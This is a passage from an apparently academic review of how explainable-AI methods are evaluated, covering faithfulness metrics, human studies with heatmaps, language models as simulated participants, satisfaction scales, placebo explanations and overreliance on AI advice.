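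*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a test of attention scores, numbers inside some text models that people often read as feature importance. The researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only these words could reveal the label, and the model learned to use them to predict it with over 97% accuracy. These words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, so a user who trusted the attention scores would have had almost no chance of finding the words the model used.

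### How researchers measure faithfulness

The most common approach is to delete features, starting with the ones that the explanation ranks highest, and watch the output. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, describes a score of this kind called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one input and *L* deletions, it is

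AOPC = [1 / (*L* + 1)] × Σ [ *f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) ], summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *L*

Here *x*⁽⁰⁾ is the original input and *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after *k* deletions. Researchers then average the score over many inputs.

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. Deleting either "funny" or "warm" lowers this by 0.3, and deleting "long" lowers it by 0.1. If an explanation ranks the words in that order, deleting them one at a time gives outputs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The explanation's score is the average drop from 0.9, which is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4 = 0.40. The reverse ranking gives outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, for a score of 0.30.

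It is less clear what deleting a feature means in a photograph. Painting pixels black creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may fall because of the black patches themselves. To avoid this, researchers can retrain the model after each round of deletions, but then they are no longer studying the original model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) also point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a deletion test favours explanation methods whose own calculations use the same filler for deleted pixels.

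The other approach measures how much an explanation overlaps with the region that researchers believe is correct. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the heatmap and the box share by the total area they cover. For text, *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes researchers comparing each word's score with the sentiment that people assigned to it.

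A box drawn by a person marks the object, which may not be what the model used. Suppose a model tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, so it does well in a deletion test but fails the pointing game. A heatmap that highlights the animal gets the opposite results. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias when a viewer mistakenly accepts the second heatmap because it matches what she would have looked at herself.

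Researchers can avoid relying on boxes drawn by people by building artificial data in which only one region carries information about the answer. Baer and colleagues note that even then, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model used that region. The two approaches can still give different results for the same explanation.

### Two claims about faithfulness

A researcher who presents a faithfulness score as evidence that a method helps users may be assuming either that people can't come to understand a model from an explanation that misdescribes it, or that people understand a model better the more faithful the explanation is. The first assumption, if true, gives developers reason to discard methods with very low scores. They need the second to justify preferring a method because it scores slightly higher than a rival.

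The second claim can't be true in general. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of an explanation that lists all of a model's internal numbers. Such an explanation would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. The claim might still hold among explanations that look alike and differ only in accuracy.

The first claim also needs a qualification. An explanation can be inexact in ways that don't hurt the user. In Arora and colleagues' editing experiment, the most useful explanation of BERT came from a simpler model trained to imitate it. People who know a subject well may also predict a model's output correctly while ignoring a bad explanation, so the claim is most plausible where people have only the explanation to rely on.

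### Making the same explanation less accurate

Baer and colleagues tested both claims with the artificial curves described earlier. Each curve was an irregular line of 200 points, with a peak or valley 30 points long added somewhere along it. The line had other bumps of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that counted. The researchers used no real AI and set the "AI's" answers themselves, Class A for a peak and Class B for a valley, so they knew exactly which stretch a correct heatmap should mark.

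The researchers made some heatmaps less accurate by shifting the coloured stretch sideways. In the 85% version, the stretch covered 85% of the peak or valley, and the rest of it fell on an uninformative part of the line. Colours, smoothness and noise were the same in every version.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw only one version. They predicted the classes of 20 practice curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted the classes of 20 test curves without being told the answers. They could see the heatmaps throughout. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

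| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

People shown heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct predicted significantly worse than people shown fully correct ones. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no significant difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They interpret this as evidence of a threshold between 70% and 100% correctness, below which explanations stop helping.

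The means are also compatible with a steady decline that stops once people are guessing. At 70% correctness, the average was already within five points of guessing, so it had little room left to fall. Whether there is a threshold or a steady decline matters to a developer, because small improvements above a threshold are wasted effort, but under a steady decline each of them helps a little.

The comparison between 85% and 100% would help to decide between these, but it was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so mild inaccuracy may have been harmless or may have caused three more errors in 20. The drop from 85% to 70% had a similar estimated loss of 8.1 points, which was statistically significant.

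The averages hide how differently people did. With fully correct heatmaps, the 23 good predictors mentioned earlier got at least 80% of the test curves right, while another group stayed close to guessing, so few people scored near the 69% average. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. So inaccuracy mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap at all.

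Even with a perfect explanation, most people could not state the rule. When asked what the AI used, only 14 of 51 mentioned peaks and valleys, and 12 of those 14 also predicted well. In the 85% group, slightly more people named the rule (17), but only eight of them predicted well. Some participants may not have understood what a heatmap is for, since 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas, not the shape of the curve beneath them.

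This is good evidence that faithfulness can be necessary but isn't enough. Participants had no knowledge of their own to use, and they learned almost nothing from heatmaps that were 70% correct, although these still covered most of the decisive stretch. The study doesn't show where existing methods stand, because nobody knows how a given deletion score translates into a percentage on this scale. Real methods may also go wrong in ways other than marking a spot slightly to one side. Since every group had a heatmap, the study can't show whether the 55% version misled people or gave them no useful information.

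### Metric scores and human results on photographs

Three earlier studies took methods that people actually use and asked whether the ones with better scores also helped users more.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, some with a heatmap as well, and asked whether the label was right. For 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers tested whether participants were more accurate when the heatmap overlapped more with a human-drawn box. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday objects, the correlations were small but positive, between 0.15 and 0.22. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of dog breeds, and with a second heatmap method on both kinds of picture, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

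The overlap scores could hardly have predicted people's accuracy here, because the heatmaps barely affected their answers. On everyday objects, participants were right 72.4% of the time without a heatmap and 72.6% with Grad-CAM. They were right 72.1% of the time with a control heatmap, which marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. Most people can recognise everyday objects without help. About two people judged each combination of photograph and heatmap, so the accuracy figures for single photographs were very rough, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Finally, the task was to judge the label, which people can do without understanding the classifier.

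Colin and colleagues measured understanding more directly, by forward simulation. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks with two classes each. The first used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background of the picture, the second used leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's output and a heatmap, then predicted the output for seven new pictures without heatmaps. They could look back at the studied pictures, so the task didn't depend on memory.

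The table gives each method's utility, which is people's accuracy with the method divided by their accuracy without explanations, combined over the three rounds. Bold figures mark a significant improvement over no explanation.

| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
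| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Deletion scores did not predict these figures. If anything, the methods with the best deletion scores were among the less useful on the two tasks where heatmaps helped. Low faithfulness also did not explain why every method failed on the foxes.

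Colin and colleagues found that how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked was a better predictor. As with the chest X-rays, a heatmap shows which part of an image the model used but not which detail in that part mattered. If both foxes have similar ears, highlighting the ears gives the user little information, and a more faithful heatmap would still highlight them.

Colin and colleagues conclude from their results with control heatmaps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on heatmaps, repeats the conclusion. The table supports this only weakly, because people with control heatmaps did slightly worse than people without explanations on two tasks and slightly better on the third.

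Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three methods using computed scores, people's performance and people's opinions. The 166 participants, who had degrees in information or communication technology, did tasks such as using heatmaps to estimate how often a classifier would be right about a given kind of picture. Grad-CAM improved performance most, while guided backpropagation, which mostly traces edges, had the best computed scores. The researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would also be best for users, because they thought human vision favours edges. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the methods. Some computed scores were associated with how well people estimated the classifier's accuracy, but often in the opposite direction to the one expected.

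Faithfulness may still matter despite the results of Colin's and Kares's studies, because the methods they compared also produce explanations that look different. Grad-CAM draws a soft coloured blob, LIME cuts out patches of the picture, and guided backpropagation produces fine lines. If people do better with the blob, the reason may be that it is easier to read, and this could outweigh a real benefit of greater faithfulness. Baer and colleagues add that the methods often had similar faithfulness scores. Their own experiment avoids both problems because its heatmaps differed only in accuracy, by amounts they chose. The image studies do support the practical conclusion that the method with the best faithfulness score may not be the one that helps users most.

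A very low automatic score is still a reason to drop a method, provided that the test suits the model and the data. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes validating the metrics by ranking methods by how much they improve people's predictions, then checking which metric gives the same ranking. Judging by the evidence since, no standard metric does so reliably.

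### Algorithms trained to use the explanation

A faithfulness score doesn't depend on what the user wants to do with the explanation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a substitute that does. Their method, SimEvals, trains a machine-learning model, the "agent", to do the task that participants would have done:

1. Write down a question with a known answer, such as "Will the model's output rise if this feature increases?"
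2. Collect many examples, each with the information that a participant would see, including the explanation.
3. Train the agent on some of the examples and their answers.
4. Test it on the rest, and repeat with a different kind of explanation.

If the agent does much better with one explanation than another, the first carries more usable information for that question. The researchers compared agents with people on the question in step 1 and on a second task, detecting whether someone had filled in missing ages in a model's training data with the average age. Eighty people from Mechanical Turk did each task, 20 for each kind of information. GAM in the table is a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

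| Task | Information | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Filled-in ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the explanations that helped the agents most also helped people. LIME was best for one question and among the worst for the other, and a single quality score for each method would not have shown this difference. SHAP's poor result on the first question fits the impossibility theorems described earlier.

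However, an agent with LIME needed only four training examples to reach 92.9% accuracy, while people who practised on 15 averaged 69.4%. The researchers think many participants learned to use LIME and others never did.

A third comparison is less convincing than it looks. Agents predicted a model's output better with LIME than with Anchor, and the researchers say this matches Hase and Bansal's experiment on students. But unlike the students in the forward tests, the agents saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, which may have revealed the answer. The human figures in the comparison also match Hase and Bansal's overall results for tabular data, which combine forward and counterfactual tests and were too uncertain to rank LIME above Anchor.

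An agent's failure is more informative than its success. If a capable agent with thousands of examples can't answer a question from an explanation, people probably can't either, unless they know something that the agent doesn't. When an agent succeeds, the answer is somewhere in the explanation, but a person may not find it, or may misread a number that the agent learned from feedback to interpret. Chen, Johnson and colleagues themselves recommend SimEvals for choosing which explanations to test on people, and advise ignoring small differences between agents.

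### Language models as participants

Large language models can read instructions written for people, so they need no special training for each study. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne with seven of them as participants. The original participants saw an app's decisions about whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether a chemical was safe. Each decision came with either its cause or a counterfactual explanation. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, then predicted the app's decisions in new cases and stated their confidence.

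The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it could see its earlier answers. A person remembers the first 16 cases while working on the next 16, but a model that could not see its earlier answers had to receive those cases again as examples.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran a larger comparison with 14 newer models that can also read images. They adapted five published studies and checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as the human participants. The average rank correlation over all models and studies was 0.65 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.67), where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

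They compared orders because language models often get the levels wrong. Suppose people score 70% with explanation A and 60% with B. A language model that scores 90% and 85% is far too accurate but still puts A first. If it scores 90% and 95%, it reverses the order. Let μ be the human average for an explanation and ε the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The model is certain to preserve the order of A and B if

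|ε_A − ε_B| < |μ_A − μ_B|

In the first case the errors are 20 and 25 points, a difference of 5, which is less than the human gap of 10. In the second they are 20 and 35, a difference of 15. When the human gap is smaller, a smaller difference between the errors can reverse the ranking, so language models are least dependable for comparing similar explanations, which is the comparison a developer refining a method usually has to make.

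A correlation of 0.65 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. With six possible orders, a random one has a one in six chance of matching exactly and an even chance of a positive correlation. In the study closest to a test of understanding, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, whereas random orders would produce two or three matches. That is some evidence of real agreement, although models trained on similar text aren't 14 independent tests.

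Participants in that study learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit, and were right 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% of the time with the three kinds of explanation. These scores are close enough that another group of people might well have produced a different ranking, but Kenny and colleagues treated this one as fixed. They also gave the language models a different task from the one people did, with invented rules and features named "x1" and "x2", because the models probably knew the real formula for blood alcohol.

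Prior knowledge caused a clearer failure in Kenny and colleagues' study of how people use AI advice. In one half of the study, participants classified short biographies. The language models did this so well without advice that explanations could barely improve their performance, and Kenny and colleagues left that half out of their main results. Poché and colleagues had the same problem with film reviews.

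Running one language model a hundred times doesn't produce a hundred different participants. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 runs were usually enough to recover a model's own ranking, which shows that the ranking is stable but not that people would agree with it. Repeated runs also don't show how many people would fail to understand an explanation. In Baer and colleagues' study, the split between people who learned to use the heatmap and those who didn't was one of the main results. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) mentions a company that sells user research "without the users", and argues that language models can complement human participants but can't replace them.

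Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to shortlist explanations before a human pilot. For simple tasks, the savings are modest. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one of their tasks at about $50, with lay participants who each took five to eight minutes. Clinicians cost far more and have little time, so Bombassei De Bona and colleagues see expert studies as a promising use for language models. Evidence for that use is limited. One of the five studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted tested healthcare professionals, who used explanations to improve a model. Agreement with these professionals was reliably better than zero for only five of the 14 language models, and two models ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order.

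## Satisfaction, trust and better decisions as evidence of understanding

In many studies with human participants, researchers never ask questions about the model that have right answers. Instead, they ask whether participants like the explanation or trust the system, or they measure whether participants make better decisions with it. People could do well on these measures without understanding the model, even though the measures may seem closer to understanding than a score calculated by a computer. The loan applicant could be pleased with her list of scores and still misread it, and a clerk could make better lending decisions just by following the system's recommendations.

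### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" a system. To measure it, they offer the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which people rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. In short form, the statements are:

- I understand from the explanation how the system works.
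- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has enough detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the system.
- It is useful to my goals.
- It shows me how accurate the system is.
- It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Someone who has completely misunderstood the system can still agree strongly with all eight statements. The scale is meant to measure perceived understanding, so this is a problem only when researchers treat a high score as evidence that users understand. Hoffman and colleagues treat the step from a satisfying explanation to a correct picture of the system as a hypothesis. They recommend testing that picture separately, for example by asking users to predict what the system will do. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), also lists satisfaction and understanding as separate things to assess.

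There is little evidence for the scale even as a measure of satisfaction. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 people judged whether each statement in a nine-item draft was essential, useful or unnecessary. On an index from −1 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, and Hoffman and colleagues cite a minimum of 0.50. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many people found confusing. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p < .08). The published scale goes up only to 40 points, so this test must have used a different version or scoring method.

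One of the bad explanations included the false claim that cruise control holds the engine's speed constant instead of the car's. A reader who doesn't already know how cruise control works has no reason to give this explanation a lower rating. Nobody checked whether the people who gave higher ratings had learned more.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the scale wasn't designed for untrained users. The objection is slightly unfair, since the scale's designers intended it for study participants who have just used a system. But specialists chose the statements, and the eight raters weren't typical users either.

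Asking people to rate more qualities of an explanation may not add much information, because their ratings may mostly reflect one overall impression. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios. The explanations they found satisfying also tended to get high ratings for completeness, consistency, feasibility and trust.

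### Why people overestimate their understanding

Someone may feel sure she knows how a flush toilet works until a child asks what happens after she presses the handle. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, a term from a 2002 study by Rozenblit and Keil. Hoffman and colleagues cite that study among several on how people overestimate their understanding of complex causal systems, and note that asking people to spell out their reasoning can correct the overestimate.

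Explanations of AI systems can produce the same illusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, which found that people who had seen explanations of only a few individual outputs overrated their understanding of the system, especially if they weren't experts in the subject. Their ratings fell after they were tested on it. Ratings also fell slightly in Kim and colleagues' experiments with bird photographs.

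Explanations of a single output probably invite this illusion because they are easy to follow. The applicant reads that her debt counted against her and understands the sentence. She notices what she doesn't know only when someone asks whether the bank would lend to her brother, who has the same debt and a higher income.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives no information about the model. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would agree to a small request even when the reason given was empty. They paid more attention to the reason when the request was more inconvenient.

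Shymanski and colleagues tested placebo explanations on 189 people recruited online. Participants chose the age at which Americans with a given income history and lifespan should start claiming their Social Security pension to receive the most money overall. A public calculator supplied the right answers. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. A third saw only the best age. Another third also got a placebo explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest also got a reason they could apply to other cases, for example that people with long lifespans should claim later to increase their monthly payments.

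Everyone then did ten new cases without help. The average error per choice was 2.52 years for people who had read real reasons, 3.05 for those who had read placebos and 2.87 for those who had read no explanation. The real reasons were significantly better than the placebos (p = .0025). Their advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonuses participants earned (p = .036) but not for their errors (p = .073).

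Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or empty. An equality test ruled out a difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale, though only just (p = .048). Satisfaction with the agent therefore didn't indicate whether an explanation was useful. The study doesn't show that any text at all will please users, because people who got placebos were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who got no explanation. With the driving policy described earlier, people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree, even though they predicted the car's moves less accurately with it.

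The test measured how well people had learned to plan a pension. Because the calculator's answers were also the right answers, the test couldn't distinguish understanding of the model from understanding of pension planning. This limitation matters less for the comparison of satisfaction, because the placebos didn't teach people about either.

### When ratings do track performance

Ratings were poor evidence of understanding in all three families of explanation. Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. People also overrated their understanding when given QCancer's charts or bird prototypes. They rated a sentence naming Ms. Pac-Man's next action almost as highly as the far more useful video.

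But people who give higher ratings sometimes perform better. In Shymanski and colleagues' study, people who thought the practice session had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), and so did people who found the explanations helpful (−0.32). Liking the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). Silva and colleagues had 286 people answer reading questions with advice from an AI agent, using seven kinds of explanation or none. Participants who rated the agent as more explainable also performed better (p = .01).

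In both studies, participants saw how well they had done before they gave their ratings. The pension planners saw their error and bonus after each choice, and Silva and colleagues' participants saw their running score. People who know they did well have good reason to say the help was useful, so these ratings may add little to the scores the researchers already had.

Feedback can't explain every case. In Towers and colleagues' study, participants' confidence tracked their accuracy with the video but not with the other explanations. A researcher who has only confidence ratings can't tell whether they track accuracy for the explanation she is testing.

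### Trust without understanding

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and someone who understands the system better may have good reason to trust it less. If the applicant learns that the bank's system refused her because of a debt she has already repaid, she should trust it less. An explanation that revealed this would do badly in any study that counts higher trust as success. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) also argues that explanations should raise trust only where it is justified.

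Empty explanations can raise trust too. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues with a system that recommended healthy choices. People trusted the system more when it gave a reason, and a placebo reason raised trust as much as a real one. The placebo can't have taught them anything about the system, so the rise in trust isn't evidence that they learned anything from the real reason.

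Misleading explanations may be more dangerous than empty ones. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people saw explanations that either revealed or hid a model's bias. People misinformed by explanations that hid the bias trusted the model almost ten times as much as people whose explanations revealed it.

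People don't accept every explanation, though. Shymanski and colleagues also mention a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps on photographs. Anyone can see that a heatmap looks wrong when it highlights empty sky next to a bird, but a sentence that restates the answer gives them nothing to object to.

### How accuracy can rise through deference

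Reliance is how people act on advice, regardless of how they feel about it. It is appropriate when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

Suppose a clerk decides 100 loan applications with advice from a system that is right on 80 of them. In the table of invented figures, the number before each arrow is for advice alone and the number after it is for advice with an explanation.

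| | Clerk follows the advice | Clerk rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | 50 → 76, correct decision | 30 → 4, underreliance |
| Advice wrong (20 cases) | 10 → 18, overreliance | 10 → 2, correct decision |

The clerk makes 50 + 10 = 60 correct decisions with advice alone and 76 + 2 = 78 with explanations. Her accuracy rises by 18 points, but she catches only two of the system's mistakes instead of ten. She could have made 80 correct decisions by following all the advice without question.

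The general case is simple when there are only two options. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the clerk follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice that she follows. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose a system's advice is correct with probability *p*, and an explanation makes a user follow correct and incorrect advice more often by the same amount *d*. Her accuracy then changes by *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *d* = (2*p* − 1) × *d*, which is positive whenever the advice is right more than half the time. If the system is right 80% of the time, following its advice ten percentage points more often raises her accuracy by six points, even if the explanation is meaningless.

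*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collected earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and found that the AI alone would have done better in every one. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on a random two thirds of the reviews and judged the rest alone would score about 75%. The result doesn't prove that people did this, but it gives no reason to think they understood the AI.

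People can also control a system well without understanding it. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which operators of a simulated industrial process could perform well even though their understanding was limited or wrong.

Explanations can also improve understanding, at least as far as a prediction test can show, without leading to better decisions. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the two-feature model's weights helped people predict its estimates, but people who saw weights were worse at correcting large mistakes. RACCER's examples likewise improved predictions of the agents' actions but not the choice between agents.

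Chen and colleagues' argument about intuitions suggests a reason: to correct a model, a person needs to know something that the model doesn't.

### Explanations when people and AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes. They chose tasks on which an AI and a person were about equally accurate, so that following the AI blindly would gain little. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who got advice also saw the AI's confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

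On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's advice and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When the AI also highlighted words to explain its advice, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference (p = .24). In the other two tasks, advice also helped people, and explaining it did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

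The average combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried an adaptive version that also explained the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

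This is strong evidence that an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge. It is weaker evidence about understanding the model, because the explanations of the logic questions had nothing to do with how the model worked. One of the researchers wrote them, partly from a test-preparation book, with a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Participants who found such an argument convincing had learned, or thought they had learned, about the question rather than the AI's reasoning.

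The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also followed a biased model's wrong advice, with or without heatmaps.

### Prediction tests and real decisions

Buçinca and colleagues asked whether the same type of explanation would do best in a prediction test and in a real decision. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and an invented AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

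In the prediction test, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then said what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. They trusted the AI that showed example meals slightly more, and 62% said they would prefer to use it.

In a second experiment, 102 people had to judge the meals themselves. This time, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and people trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with example meals (p = .01).

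This study gives strong evidence against relying on ratings. Participants preferred one explanation in the prediction test and the other when making real decisions, where the one they preferred protected them less well against the AI's errors. Researchers often cite the study as a warning against prediction tests, but its evidence for that is weaker. The two explanations tied in the prediction test and led to similar overall accuracy in the real decisions, so the results differed only for cases in which the AI was wrong. The prediction test was also poor, because participants could see the true answer and would have matched the AI about 75% of the time by always giving it. They scored lower than that, so the test gives little sign that anyone understood the AI with either explanation.

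The decision results also show why overall accuracy needs breaking down. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with unexplained advice and 74% with explained advice, so most of the improvement came without any explanation. People would also have scored almost exactly 74% by following every recommendation. Instead, they gave the right answer for roughly half or more of the AI's mistakes, but lost that advantage by rejecting some correct advice.

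Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks differ because a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can ignore it. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, eight preferred the example meals, as in the prediction test. Having to talk may have made them think harder about the explanations. If this account is right, a prediction test measures what people can learn from an explanation when they pay attention, while the results of a decision test also depend on whether they pay attention.

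### When explanations reduce overreliance

Reading an explanation takes effort, so people may reasonably skip one that doesn't save them any. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possibilities. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion by highlighting a path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

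In small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the path as without it. In the largest mazes, which were 50 × 50 squares, the path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Following a path to check whether it crosses a wall is quicker than solving a maze of that size alone.

Overreliance also depended on the format of the explanation. It was higher when the AI gave the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right") than when it highlighted the path, and no lower than with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

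These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable. They also help explain why other studies found no benefit, since checking an argument about a logic question can take as much effort as answering the question. But Vasconcelos and colleagues built their explanations so that every mistake was visible, and mistakes in a list of feature scores usually aren't as easy to see as a path through a wall.

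Better reliance also doesn't mean that people understood the AI. Someone who sees the line cross a wall knows that this suggestion is wrong, and would know it just as well if a stranger had drawn the line. She still doesn't know how the AI searches for a path or which kind of maze it will fail on next.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. It compiled 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, people with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and in all five the explanation made the answer easy to check. In three more, people with explanations also did better than both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining 21, people with explanations did not beat the better of the two alone. Most of those explanations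 were feature importance.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when the results were already available, and they offer no independent measure of how easy an answer is to check. The 29 tasks also don't include newer work with language models. If the claim is right, accuracy on a decision task is an especially poor measure of understanding, because the most useful explanations don't have to describe the model at all. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for helping people make decisions. Their claim covers only people deciding single cases with an AI's advice, not people debugging or auditing a model.

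### Judging an explanation by its value for a decision

If explanations can improve decisions without producing understanding, perhaps researchers should measure decisions instead of understanding. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, defends a version of this view in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, which summarizes a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. They argue that anyone who proposes an explanation method should specify a task the explanations are meant to improve and how people are expected to use them.

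They describe the task using decision theory. A person chooses an action without knowing the true state of the world, for example whether an applicant will repay. A scoring rule assigns a score to each action in each state. A signal, such as the applicant's file, gives the person some information about the state. The value of the signal is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who has it, minus the average score of one who knows only how common each state is.

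Suppose a right lending decision scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 70% of applicants would repay. Someone who knows only this does best by lending to everyone, for an average of 0.70. If an ideal decision-maker with the files scores 0.90, the files are worth 0.20. Hullman proposes to compare three quantities:

- *Theoretic value* is that 0.20. If the ideal score with the files were only 0.72, lending to everyone would already be nearly as good as possible, and the task could show little about any explanation.
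- *Potential complementary value* is what the files add to people's own judgement. If an ideal decision-maker who sees only the clerks' unaided decisions scores 0.75, the files could add another 0.15.
- *Behavioural value* is the gain in an experiment with real people. If clerks score 0.78 with advice and 0.80 with an explanation as well, it is 0.02.

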